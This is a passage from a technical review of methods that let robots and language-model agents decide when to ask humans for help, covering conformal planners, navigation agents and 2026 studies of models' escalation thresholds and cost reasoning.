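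The theorem also concerns the number of options in the set, but a user cares more about the number of questions. Suppose the target coverage is 80%, and a robot gets 100 instructions and its probabilities are exactly right. In 50 of them, the user means one of two bowls, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. In the other 50, the user wants a mug put in one of five cupboards, one with a probability of 60% and the others with 10% each.

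A threshold of 0.20 keeps both bowls and only the likeliest cupboard. Coverage is 100% for the bowls and 60% for the cupboards, which averages 80%. The sets have 1.5 options on average, and the robot asks 50 questions. The robot could instead always take the likelier bowl and ask about the cupboards, offering all five, in half of the mug cases. Coverage would then be 80% for both bowls and mugs. The sets would have 2 options on average, but the robot would ask only 25 questions.

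The smallest sets led to twice as many questions. They also made the robot ask when it was 80% sure and act when it was 60% sure, the opposite of what the cost rule recommends. This happens because each option's probability is compared separately with a fixed threshold. One alternative at 20% passes and triggers a question, while four alternatives at 10% each fail and the robot acts, even though the four together are twice as likely to include the right option.

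The smallest set can be empty. If five options each have a probability of about 20% and the threshold is 30%, the set contains none of them. KnowNo asks for help whenever the set doesn't contain exactly one option, so the robot would ask, but it would have no options to offer the person. Sadinle and colleagues suggest filling empty sets with the most likely answer or lowering the thresholds until no set is empty.

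Ren and colleagues suggest future work on reducing the number of questions by producing as many one-option sets as possible. Later planners have worked on this problem, including one by Liang and colleagues that has the language model write out its reasoning before the conformal step.

### What the success guarantee assumes

Coverage is how often the prediction set contains the right action, but a set that contains it doesn't guarantee that the robot completes the task. To infer task success from coverage, Ren and colleagues assume that the person always picks the correct option when the set contains it. If the person picks wrongly 5% of the time and the robot asks on 67% of tasks, the success rate can drop by about 3 percentage points.

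The guarantees also assume that the scene description is correct. In the toy food test, the camera system often confused dark items such as the peanut butter and the meat patty, so the researchers avoided putting them in the same scene. A robot in a home can't choose which objects appear together. If it labels a metal bowl as plastic, the prediction set may contain a single confident but wrong action.

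The third assumption is that the robot can carry out the action it chooses. In the toy food test, grasping failed only once in KnowNo's 50 trials, partly because the researchers had put clear tape on items such as the donut to give the suction gripper a smooth surface. In the kitchen, about 86% of actions succeeded. The plan was correct in 87% of cases, and multiplying the two rates gives about 75%, close to the 76% of tasks that the robot completed. The robot therefore met its 85% target for planning but fell 9 points short of it for completed tasks. Ren and colleagues hope to include perception and control errors in the calibration, which would restore the guarantee but make the robot ask for help more often.

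Calibration takes human work as well. Labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and about four hours for multi-step ones. Ren and colleagues imagine a robot collecting its examples in the user's home, with the user stating what they meant each time. With a help rate of 67%, KnowNo saves 33 questions per 100 instructions compared with a robot that always asks. If labelling an example takes as long as answering a question, a user who labelled all 400 would recover that time after about 1,200 instructions. Sharing one calibration set among many homes would spread the work, but only if the homes have similar scenes and their users give similar instructions.

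## Conformal planners that ask fewer questions

A robot can meet a conformal guarantee by always asking for help. *CoFineLLM* began with a model that did this. Gemma3-1B, a small open language model from Google, had to choose among six actions at each step of a simulated task. It was confident in a wrong action every time, so calibration kept all six actions in every prediction set. The planner asked for help at every step, and all its plans were correct, exceeding the 95% target.

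Calibration sets the threshold but does not change the model's confidence scores. *LBAP* (2024), which describes a related planner, criticizes KnowNo for doing nothing to improve these scores beyond posing a multiple-choice question. Later planners try to ask fewer questions by showing the model worked examples, adjusting how widely it spreads its confidence across the options, retraining it, or matching the kind of help to the problem.

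### Worked examples before scoring

In introspective planning, Liang and colleagues have the model reason about an instruction before it scores the options. The reasoning follows examples from a knowledge base of 400 tasks. For each task, a person supplies the acceptable options, and the language model then writes a short explanation of why they are right. The program stores the explanation with an embedding of the instruction, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

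When a new instruction arrives, the program retrieves the three stored tasks with the most similar embeddings and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes its own explanation and chooses a letter, and the conformal step runs as in KnowNo. For the metal and plastic bowls, the model noted the danger of metal in its explanation and chose the plastic one. Other examples leave the choice open, as when "that drink" could mean either of two sodas. Without the human answers, models often wrote misleading example explanations.

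Liang and colleagues also built Safe Mobile Manipulation, a benchmark that adds safety to the kitchen tasks. Some instructions are ambiguous until the robot considers safety, as with the two bowls. Others remain ambiguous afterwards, such as a request to bake cookies when there is a glass tray, a metal tray and a plastic one. A third group is clear but dangerous, such as "Put the metal bowl in the microwave", and the correct response is "an option not listed here". The benchmark measures how often the robot takes an unsafe action and how often its prediction set contains one. The second measure matters because a robot that offers to put a plastic tray in the oven relies on the person to notice the danger.

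With GPT-4 Turbo and a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo asked for help on 77.5% of the 200 test tasks and succeeded on 84.5%, while introspective planning asked on 63% and succeeded on 87.5%. The reported percentages imply that 78 of the instructions were clear. KnowNo asked needlessly about 40 of those, and introspective planning about 5. With introspective planning, 3% of prediction sets included an unsafe option, compared with 7% for KnowNo, but the robot went ahead with an unsafe action in 1.5% of tasks, compared with 1% for KnowNo, a difference of one task.

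The conformal step made the planner worse on this test. When Liang and colleagues had the model list the valid options after its explanation, without the conformal step, it succeeded on 96.5% of tasks, never asked about a clear instruction, and listed exactly the right options 93% of the time, compared with 58% for the conformal version. The simpler version has no guaranteed limit on its error rate, so a designer has to choose between that guarantee and better benchmark results.

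The guarantee still holds with the added reasoning because the explanation is part of how the model produces its scores. The calibration tasks must go through the same retrieval step and should not be in the knowledge base, or the model would retrieve their answers and score better than it will on new instructions. A knowledge base of 100 to 200 tasks worked nearly as well as a larger one, but those tasks need labels in addition to the 400 used for calibration. On the original kitchen tasks, the version without the conformal step cost $9.80 to run, compared with $4.80 for KnowNo.

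### Limits on both errors and requests

Standard conformal prediction lets the user limit errors but not questions. Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, built a planner that can limit both. For example, a user might allow it to fail in 20% of tasks and ask for help in at most 10%.

The planner, RCIP, starts from what the person might want. Suppose a robot is sorting a carrot, and the bins hold vegetables, toys and orange things. A prediction model gives each possible intent a probability, and the planner works out the action for each one. If two intents, such as "with the vegetables" and "with the produce", lead to the same action, RCIP adds their probabilities. It asks only when the remaining intents call for different actions.

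RCIP tunes a temperature as well as the threshold. The temperature controls how sharply a model concentrates its probability on its most likely option. Halving it squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The order of the options for any one object stays the same, but the comparison between objects can change.

Suppose the model gives the carrot 0.40 for vegetables, 0.40 for orange things and 0.20 for toys, and gives a toy crab, which belongs with the toys, 0.58 for toys and 0.42 for orange things. To keep both plausible bins for the carrot, the threshold can be no higher than 0.40. That also keeps both bins for the crab, so the robot asks about both objects. Halving the temperature changes the carrot's two main bins to 0.44 each, and the crab's to 0.66 for toys and 0.34 for orange things. A threshold of 0.44 now keeps both bins for the carrot but only the toys for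 the crab, so the robot asks one question instead of two.

Lidard and colleagues tried 2,000 thresholds with each of five temperatures on 400 calibration scenarios. For each pair, they tested whether the data were strong enough to rule out an error rate above the limit, and did the same for the help rate. They kept only the pairs that passed both tests, with at most a 1% chance of keeping any pair that breaks a limit. The tests are strict enough that, for a 15% error limit, a pair can fail on only about 40 of the 400 scenarios (10%) and still pass, even before any allowance for testing many pairs.

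The limit on requests is looser in tasks with several steps, because a robot that has made a mistake may ask more often than it did in calibration. The proof therefore adds the error limit to the calibrated help rate. If the error limit is 15% and the user wants requests in at most 40% of tasks, the planner must calibrate the help rate to 25%. If the user's limits are too strict for the prediction model, no setting passes, and the user learns this before the robot starts work.

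The main experiments fixed the error limit and compared how often each planner asked. KnowNo received the same list of possible intents as RCIP.

| Test | Correct plans, RCIP | Correct plans, KnowNo | Tasks with a request, RCIP | Tasks with a request, KnowNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars in narrow hallways (simulated) | 86% | 87% | 27% | 58% |
| Moving around a person at home (simulated) | 86% | 88% | 0% | 58% |
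| Sorting objects with one arm (real) | 76% | 75% | 87% | 98% |
| Sorting objects with two arms (real) | 75% | 75% | 85% | 93% |

The home result is hard to interpret. RCIP never asked, yet it succeeded on 86% of tasks, while a planner that always took the model's top choice succeeded on 61%. Lidard and colleagues attribute the gain to the temperature and the merging of intents, but 25 points is a lot for a robot that received no extra information from the person. The hallway test is better evidence. The gains on real robots were smaller, and the robots still asked in most tasks. The one-arm figures are also uncertain because the paper reports a help rate of 93% per step, which should not exceed the rate per task when all tasks are the same length.

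In the hallway test, three successively better prediction models cut RCIP's help rate further, from 27% to 4% to 0%, and its success rate did not fall.

The error guarantee still holds, and the method adds a limit on requests. Both assume that the person's intent is on the planner's list and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. Collecting the calibration data on real robots took about 8 hours. In simulation, Lidard and colleagues trained the prediction models on 10,000 scenarios, which took about 4 hours per environment on one graphics card. The real robots used GPT-4V without further training.

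### Training the model for smaller sets

*CoFineLLM* improves the scores by fine-tuning the language model, which means continuing its training on examples of the robot's task. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, rewards the model for putting more probability on the correct action. CoFineLLM adds a penalty for prediction sets that contain more than one action:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × penalty.

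Let p be the probability of the correct action, r the highest probability of any wrong action and δ the conformal threshold. The penalty is r − δ when both p and r are above the threshold, and zero otherwise. For example, if the threshold is 0.30, the correct action has probability 0.52 and the likeliest wrong action has 0.34, the penalty is 0.04. If the wrong action falls to 0.25, it drops out of the set and the penalty is zero. The penalty is also zero if the correct action has probability 0.20, so the model learns to choose correctly before it learns to narrow its options. The weight λ was 0.1 in the main test.

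The threshold depends on the model's scores, which change during training, so the program recalculates it from calibration examples every 10 training passes. An earlier objective, designed for image classifiers, penalized large sets even when they lacked the correct action. It failed here because the starting model assigned such high confidence to its wrong answers that small changes to its parameters barely affected the loss, and the help rate stayed at 100%.

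The test used grid-world missions such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key", each with a written description of where everything was. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma3-1B on 4,000 missions and tested it on 400 others, averaging the results over three runs. They trained for 95% coverage and also tested the same model at other coverage targets.

| Target coverage | Average set size, ordinary fine-tuning | Average set size, CoFineLLM | Steps with a request, ordinary fine-tuning | Steps with a request, CoFineLLM |
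|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.037 | 1.010 | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.077 | 1.046 | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 1.138 | 1.109 | 12.7% | 9.7% |
| 96% | 1.159 | 1.154 | 14.4% | 13.3% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, which cut the help rate at the 95% target from 100% to 12.7%. The conformal penalty cut it by another 3 points. This reduction still mattered because a single request is enough to interrupt a mission, and the share of missions with no request rose from 41% to 50%. The benefit almost vanished at the 96% target, where requests are most frequent.

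The researchers then moved the model to a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, keeping the threshold from the original grid. Over 80 missions, CoFineLLM asked on 6.0% of steps and had 98.1% coverage, compared with 11.7% and 95.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. The kinds of mission were the same, and CoFineLLM asked less often than it had on the original grid, so the new missions may have been easier. A wheeled robot with an arm also carried out some of the plans in a miniature town.

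Fine-tuning preserves the guarantee if the designer calibrates the finished model on examples not used in training. The guarantee does not extend to the new grid, where high coverage was observed but is not assured. The method also needs thousands of missions with known correct plans, which are easy to generate in a simulator but hard to collect in a kitchen. It also requires changing the model's parameters, so it is most useful for small models that run on the robot itself.

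### Choosing between a question and a correction

The three planners above respond to every uncertain case by asking what the person wants. Uncertainty-aware policy steering, the method behind the block-fitting robot of Yuan and colleagues, also handles cases where the robot cannot do what the person wants. At each stage of a task, the robot samples 10 motions, and a world model, a network trained to predict what the cameras will see, simulates the outcome of each. A vision-language model describes the outcomes, and the program merges identical descriptions into a list of options and adds "none of the above".

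As in KnowNo, the robot acts if the prediction set contains one motion. If the set contains several options, the robot asks a question, rewrites the instruction to include the answer, and scores the options again. If the set contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take control and correct its motion, and it later learns from the correction.

This works only if the model gives "none of the above" enough probability. Suppose a person says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and all 10 sampled motions lead to the right-hand hole. A model that scores the options directly tends to pick the right-hand hole and ignore the chance that the person is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues instead have the model list what the person might mean, estimate how likely each meaning is, and score the options separately for each one. The final score is the average of these scores,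 weighted by likelihood.

For example, suppose the model thinks there is a 60% chance that the person means the right-hand hole. If they do, the right-hand motion gets 0.95 and "none" gets 0.05. If they mean the left-hand hole, the scores swap. The weighted averages are 0.59 for the right-hand motion and 0.41 for "none". With a threshold of 0.30, both stay in the set, so the robot asks which hole. If the answer is "left", "none" rises to 0.95 and the robot asks for a correction.

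Yuan and colleagues also require the prediction set to contain every acceptable option, rather than at least one as in KnowNo, so that the person sees all the plausible choices. They prove that this stronger coverage holds for the whole task. However, it leads to extra requests when the person doesn't mind which option the robot takes. For example, the instructions they labelled ambiguous include "move the cup into any bin so the table is usable", which needs no question.

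They tested the method on a real robot arm that put a cup in one of two bins or fitted a block into one of two holes. Each success rate below comes from 20 trials, so one trial changes the rate by 5 percentage points. The uncalibrated method chooses the option the model ranks highest.

| Method | Cup, clear instruction | Cup, ambiguous | Block, clear instruction | Block, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
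| Original policy | 35% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| Uncalibrated choice of motion | 80% | 50% | 65% | 40% |
| Calibrated, with questions | 85% | 65% | 70% | 55% |
| The same, after learning from corrections | 90% | 80% | 75% | 70% |

On clear instructions, choosing among imagined motions brought most of the gain, and calibrated questions added only one success per task, compared with three on ambiguous instructions. Learning from corrections helped further, but it also made the robot less cautious. In the cup task, the robot took a wrong action in 3 of 40 trials before learning and 6 of 40 afterwards, while the number of trials in which it rightly asked for help instead of acting fell from 6 to 0.

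The robot needed less physical help than with the alternative methods. A person controlled it for 6% of the cup task and 5% of the block task, compared with 10% and 6% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% and 26% when disagreement among several copies of the policy triggered the takeover. These figures count each question as one time step, however long the person takes to answer, and leave out the attention of the person who has to watch throughout.

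The test provides little evidence about unfamiliar requests because the cup instructions came from the same list as the calibration instructions, although the robot sampled new motions each time. Cases beyond its ability were also rare. For about 5 of the 20 clear cup instructions, none of the sampled placements would have done what the person asked.

The guarantee covers the choice of response, not whether the cup ends up in the bin, assuming that the world model predicts correctly and the descriptions are accurate. Yuan and colleagues used only 80 calibration instructions per task. With so few, the coverage from any one calibration set typically differs from the 85% average by about 4 points. They trained the world model for the real arm on 350 recorded runs, and each decision takes 10 imagined motions and three scoring queries to the vision-language model. After the robot learns from corrections,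 its motions change, so someone has to calibrate it again.

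## Navigation agents that learn when to ask for directions

Unlike a tabletop robot, which can usually see every object its instruction might refer to, an agent looking for a towel in an unfamiliar house sees one room at a time and may take ten steps before a wrong turn becomes obvious. It therefore has to detect when it is lost as well as when an instruction is unclear. Researchers study this in simulators, many built from photographs of real buildings. The agent usually has a camera view but no map, and it can ask a simulated helper for directions. Tests in buildings the agent did not see in training show whether its rule for asking still works there.

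Four systems from 2018 to 2022 used small neural networks trained to navigate and decide when to ask for directions. Current models navigate far better, even without help, but the older systems are still useful for their training signals, the labels or rewards that teach an agent when asking is worthwhile.

### A budget and a hand-written teacher

In *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention*, Nguyen, Dey and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on requests such as "Find a pillow in one of the bedrooms". The agent could signal for help at any step. An advisor program then replied with the next four actions on the shortest path, in words such as "turn 60 degrees left, go forward 2 steps", and the agent had to carry them out.

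Each task had a help budget. If T is the number of steps allowed, k the number of actions in each answer and τ the share of steps that the answers may cover, the budget is

B = τT/k.

Nguyen and colleagues set τ to 0.4 and k to 4, so a 20-step task allowed two requests. The longest tasks had 25 steps, which works out to 2.5 requests, so the program randomly allowed two or three.

The agent learned when to ask by imitation. During training, a teacher program with the full map marked the steps at which the agent should ask, and a network learned to predict those marks from the camera image, the remaining budget and the agent's action probabilities. The teacher marked a step if any of these conditions held:

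- The agent was more than 8 metres from the shortest path.
- Its action probabilities were close to uniform, as measured by entropy.
- It had stayed in the same place for nine steps.
- It had at least as many requests left as steps, so part of the budget was about to go unused.
- It had reached the goal, but its most likely action was to walk on.

An ideal teacher would ask only when help improved the outcome. Nguyen and colleagues explain that identifying those moments takes a lot of computation, even with a full map, because it depends on what the agent would do without help. The agent's behavior depends on the internal state of its network, which consists of hundreds of numbers, and on a navigation policy that changes throughout training. A decision about whether to ask that is right for the current policy may be wrong a few updates later.

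In unseen buildings, the agent found the object in 6.4% of tasks without help, 25.1% when it asked at random steps, and 34.5% when it used the learned trigger. Asking at random produced about two-thirds of the learned trigger's gain. An agent trained with only the entropy, standstill and budget conditions succeeded in 35.5% of tasks, about the same as the agent trained with all five conditions. Agents trained with only the other two conditions never exceeded 9%.

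The three useful conditions don't require a map, so an agent could check them without learning anything. For the other two, the agent has to guess from its camera view whether it has strayed or arrived. Nguyen and colleagues think the agent failed to learn this partly because it had memorized the training routes by the end of training, so it made few mistakes and had few examples of when to ask.

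### Confusion between two actions

In *Just Ask*, Chi et al. (2019) used a simpler signal. Their agent followed written route instructions, which can be ambiguous, for example when the route goes through "the doorway" and there are two. It asked for help if the probabilities of its two most likely actions differed by less than a threshold, and a simulated user replied with the correct next move. If the left doorway has a probability of 0.48 and the right one 0.42, the difference is 0.06, so the agent asks at a threshold of 0.1.

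This signal can catch cases that the entropy condition misses. If Nguyen and colleagues' agent gave two of its six actions a 50% probability each, it would not count as confused, but Chi and colleagues' agent would ask for help in the same situation.

Chi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a second agent, which could ask a question as an extra action but received a penalty for each one. The agent gained 2 points for a success and lost 2 for a failure. Other rewards aside, a penalty of 0.1 makes a question worthwhile if the answer raises the chance of success by more than 2.5 percentage points. Without an additional reward for staying close to the described route, the agent asked at every step.

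In unseen buildings, the threshold agent completed 80.7% of routes with 2.0 questions per route, compared with 47.1% without help. The reinforcement-learning agent completed 73.2% with 1.9 questions. In the training buildings, the reinforcement-learning agent did slightly better, completing 79.0% of routes with 1.25 questions per route, while the threshold agent, at a lower setting, completed 75.9% with 1.34. This suggests that the learned trigger adapted to the training buildings in ways that did not carry over to new ones.

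The learned agent coped better with wrong directions than the threshold agent. Chi and colleagues made the simulated user answer each question wrongly with a fixed probability, usually by pointing in a direction close to the right one. When 40% of answers were wrong, the threshold agent still asked about two questions, and its success rate fell from 80.7% to 56.2%. The learned agent asked more questions as the user became less reliable. At that error rate it asked 4.4 questions instead of 1.9, and its success rate barely changed, at 72.2%.

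### Judging a moment after the route is over

*Help, Anna!* (Nguyen and Daumé, 2019) introduces a way to label the moments when the agent was lost. Its teacher labels each step only after the agent has finished the whole route, so it can use what the agent did next instead of having to predict it.

The teacher marks a step as "lost" if the agent never got closer to its target afterwards. For example, an agent 12 metres from a mug at step 6 was lost at that step if it never gets closer than 12 metres again, but not if it comes within 9 metres at step 10, even if it then wanders off. The teacher also marks steps at which the agent was uncertain and its most likely action was wrong. The agent should ask at a step with either mark, unless it has already asked at that location.

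Nguyen and Daumé prove that this teacher correctly identifies when the agent would make no further progress alone. The "lost" mark doesn't show that an answer would have helped, and the teacher asks either way because it applies no penalty for requests.

In this simulator, the agent can ask for help only when it is within 2 metres of a helper, and each helper knows only certain routes. The helper replies with directions that a person originally wrote for one of those routes, plus a picture of where to stop. The agent may need several helpers to reach the mug.

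A separate part of the network, the reason classifier, learns to predict which of the teacher's conditions hold, so the agent can give a reason for each request. When it predicted that the agent was lost, it was right 77% of the time, but it missed more than half of the steps at which the agent was lost. Its main benefit in unseen buildings was fewer requests. In validation tests, agents with and without it succeeded on about 45% of tasks, but the agent with it made 4.5 requests per task, compared with 8.1 for the agent without it.

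In the final test in unseen buildings, the agent succeeded on 45.4% of tasks with 4.4 requests, compared with 8.1% without help. It succeeded on 36.0% with 6.6 requests when it asked at random steps, and on 33.6% with 7.1 requests when it asked every five steps. These figures come from the corrected evaluation that Nguyen and Daumé recommend. An agent that followed every answer perfectly would have succeeded on 79.0% of tasks with 3.0 requests, so misread directions caused more failures than poorly timed questions.

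### When nobody answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Good Time to Ask*, trained an agent to find objects in computer-generated kitchens. The agent could ask whether the object was in view, and the helper replied by marking the object's exact position in the camera image. Success earned 10 points, and asking a question carried the same 0.01-point penalty as taking a step or any other action.

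With so little to discourage asking, questions made up 42% of the agent's actions in new kitchens. By Zhang and colleagues' measure, the agent asked 70% of those questions when it should already have had a good idea of where the object was. The measure assumes that the agent remembers everything it has seen, so it probably overstates how many questions were unnecessary.

Zhang and colleagues then tested agents without a helper. They also trained agents that had a helper in only some tasks. The table gives success rates for familiar kinds of objects in new kitchens.

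| Helper during training | Helper answers in the test | Nobody answers in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 18.6% |
| In 25% of tasks | 35.7% | 23.1% |
| In 75% of tasks | 50.1% | 18.1% |
| Always | 71.4% | 1.3% |

Without help, the agent trained with constant help did far worse than the agent trained with none. Training with an occasional helper fixed this, but the resulting agent made less use of help when it was available. By these figures, the agent trained with constant help has the highest average success rate only if a helper is available in more than about 44% of tasks.

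### A multimodal model that decides what to ask

*Ask to Evolve* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoLife, a system that gives a general-purpose multimodal model tools for looking, moving, remembering places and asking a person, without training it to ask. The model decides when to ask and writes the question itself. There is no uncertainty score or threshold for a designer to adjust, only a limit of ten exchanges per subtask.

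In simulation, a second session of the same model acts as the guide. The guide has the agent's position, the target and the shortest path, and it answers with landmarks and relative directions. In one test, the agent had to "find the dresser" in a house with several dressers. It asked about a dresser beside a turquoise bed, learned that the right one was in a bedroom with a pink bedspread, and then went to the wrong pink bedroom. It had to ask more questions to find the right room.

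With GPT-6 Astra as the model, EvoLife completed 86 of 100 written routes without asking questions and all 100 when it asked an average of 1.66 questions per route. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a cheaper model, improved from 55% to 98% with an average of 3.21 questions. In two tests that began with only an object category, such as "table", GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 99% and 100% of tasks with about three questions per task.

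EvoLife also stores each answer with the place it concerns, pictures, and a description. When GPT-6 Astra repeated the 100 routes with these records, it completed all of them without asking. This shows that the agent can reuse directions but not that it can find new destinations in a familiar building. Chi and colleagues tested this harder case by retraining their agent on routes it had completed with help. On different routes in the same buildings, it then succeeded 55% of the time without asking, compared with 50% for an agent retrained on automatically generated instructions.

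The following table gives results in unseen buildings or kitchens. The tasks differ, so the useful comparison is between success with and without help in each row.

| System | Task | Success without help | Success with help | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Find an object | 6.4% | 34.5% | At most 3 |
| Chi and colleagues, threshold agent | Follow a route | 47.1% | 80.7% | 2.0 |
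| Nguyen and Daumé | Find an object | 8.1% | 45.4% | 4.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, constant help in training | Find an object | 18.6% | 71.4% | 42% of actions |
| Sheng and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | Follow a route | 86% | 100% | 1.7 |

Strong models now have less to gain from help with written routes. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) tested general-purpose models on 100-task samples from six benchmarks, using only camera images and basic movement commands. The best models beat published scores and came close to or surpassed a human tester.

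### How much the answers give away

Many of EvoLife's questions are about whether the agent has arrived. Sheng and colleagues measured the value of the answers by making the agent stop the first time it asked such a question. Success on the written routes fell from 100% to 90%, so about 10 of the 14 percentage points gained by asking depended on asking about arrival and then correcting course. On one set of object searches, which required stopping within 25 centimetres of an accepted viewpoint, success fell from 100% to 69%.

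In *Ask When It Pays*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) give each type of question a penalty based on how much its answer usually reveals, from 0.103 for confirming a target to 0.240 for directions. A successful task scores e^(−total penalty) instead of 1, so asking for one confirmation and one set of directions reduces the score to 0.71.

If all of GPT-6 Astra's questions were of the type with the smallest penalty, its 100% with help would fall to about 85% after deducting these penalties, no better than its 86% without help. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's 98% would fall to about 70%, still well above its 55% without help. The comparison is rough because Zhao and colleagues derived the penalties for a different task, but it suggests that asking benefits the weaker model more, even after penalties.

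Their own agent succeeded on 35.3% of object searches with 3.57 questions per task, compared with 20.0% without questions. They report that asking raised the score that penalizes questions from 14.2% to 21.4%. However, by their definition, an agent that never asks should have a penalized score equal to its success rate, 20.0%. The gain after the penalty may therefore be only 1.4 points.

### What simulated helpers leave untested

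In four of the five systems, the simulated helper can compute the agent's position and the best route from the map. The kitchen helper has the exact outline of the object. A person answering by phone would first have to use a picture or a description to work out where the robot was. Simulated helpers also reply before the agent's next move, while a person may take minutes or not reply at all. Zhang and colleagues tested only a helper that was either available for a whole task or absent throughout.

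Simulated mistakes are easier to overcome than many real ones. The simulated user in Chi and colleagues' work errs with the same probability on every question, so another question may get a better answer. But a person who wrongly believes that the bathroom is on the left will probably repeat the mistake when asked again.

The answers that helped most in simulation may also be the hardest for people to give. In Zhang and colleagues' new kitchens, the agent succeeded on 71.4% of tasks when the helper outlined the object, 23.7% when the helper answered yes or no, and 18.6% without help. In Sheng and colleagues' main tests, the agent and the guide use the same model, so they may describe rooms in similar ways and understand each other better than a robot and a person would.

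Sheng and colleagues also ran EvoLife on a real robot, which completed three tasks on one floor of a building over two days. It travelled about 87 metres from an office to a lift, asking for directions on the way. When it returned, the office door was closed, so it asked someone nearby to open it. The next morning, after checking which destination the user meant, it loaded the saved map and found a glass office it had passed the day before. The researchers did not repeat the tasks without letting the robot ask questions, so the trial shows that it can ask for help but not how much the help improved its success rate.

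## Whether language models weigh confidence against cost

The model in EvoLife must decide for itself when a question is worth asking. Two experiments from 2026 varied the relevant numbers stated in the prompt to test whether language models can apply the cost rule on their own.

### Thresholds that nobody set

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used records of real human decisions: whether hotel guests cancelled their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a comment toxic, and which of two films someone rated higher. A model read a case, predicted the outcome, and then chose whether to implement its prediction or escalate the case to a human.

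Most prompts also contained an accuracy signal, a finding from a simple statistical model trained on the same records. For example, one signal was that 91% of loan applications were approved when the applicant's credit score was above 700. With that figure in the prompt, the choice to escalate depends less on how well the model can estimate its own abilities.

The researchers estimated each model's implicit threshold by fitting a straight line to the share of cases it escalated against the accuracy of its predictions, then finding the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%. For example, a model that escalates 80% of cases at 60% accuracy and 40% at 90% accuracy has an implicit threshold of 82.5%. The last column here shows the cost ratio at which that threshold would be the right one under the cost rule.

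| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in requests, that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means that the fitted escalation rate stays above 50% even when the predictions are always right. These prompts did not mention costs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But if a company replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano and kept the same instructions, its system would go from treating an error as twice as bad as a request for help to treating it as eleven times as bad. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. The figures are approximate because some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily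 as accuracy rose.

The researchers then removed the signal and used the same line in reverse, to infer a model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. For the model in the example, a 60% escalation rate would imply an estimate of 75%. Inferred accuracy was higher than real accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's average inferred accuracy was 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated itself by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated itself by up to 27 points on toxic comments.

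### Stating the costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added a sentence to the prompt for two of the models saying that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. At that ratio, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. They also let the models reason for longer. This table gives the share of cases in which each model made the lower-cost choice.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
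|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B improved only when it was both given the costs and allowed to reason. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but made it escalate less. GPT-5-mini improved with either change alone, but with both it still chose the more costly option in about one in eight cases.

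Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B worked much better. The training examples spelled out the calculation: read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result is above 1. Training covered three of the four datasets and ratios from 2 to 50. In tests on all four datasets with three ways of wording the costs, the model chose correctly every time in 11 of the 12 combinations and 98.3% of the time in the other. It made no errors on the film ratings, the dataset left out of training.

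Without the accuracy signal, the model's score fell to about 84% on the two datasets tested. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but with an accuracy figure it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%. A model that always wrote 80% would act at cost ratios of 2 and 4 and escalate at 8 and above. Those choices are often right at the lowest and highest ratios, so the 84% overstates the model's ability. At a ratio of 4, where the true accuracy matters most, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training taught it to apply the cost rule but not to estimate its own chance of being right.

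### Asking at a guaranteed loss

In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ranging from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question with four answers and a fifth option to consult an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, whether the model or the expert gave it. Consulting deducted a fixed fee plus a charge for waiting, and these deductions were sometimes large enough that consulting was certain to score lower than answering directly.

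The prompt stated the expert's accuracy (60%, 80% or 95%), the fee (0, 0.1 or 0.2 points) and the waiting cost (six levels from 0 to 1.5 points). That makes 54 combinations, and every model faced all of them on the same 2,291 questions. The researchers measured each model's confidence separately, with a prompt that did not mention the expert, and calibrated it on other questions. The best policy is then to ask when

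confidence < expert accuracy − fee − waiting cost,

which is the rule for imperfect helpers with the cost of an error set to 1.

At a waiting cost of 1.5, a correct answer from the expert scores at most −0.5, while a wrong answer from the model scores 0, so asking is a mistake even if the confidence estimates are worthless. All seven models still asked, on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. Six of them asked more often at this cost than when waiting was free, by 3.7 to 15.1 percentage points.

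Raising the waiting cost from 0 to 0.1 should have lowered the help rate by 10 to 16 percentage points, but in four models it raised the rate by 12 to 14. Mentioning a wait seems to matter more than the size of the waiting cost. When no points were at stake, adding that the expert would reply after 0 seconds increased the help rate in five of the seven models, by as much as 23 percentage points.

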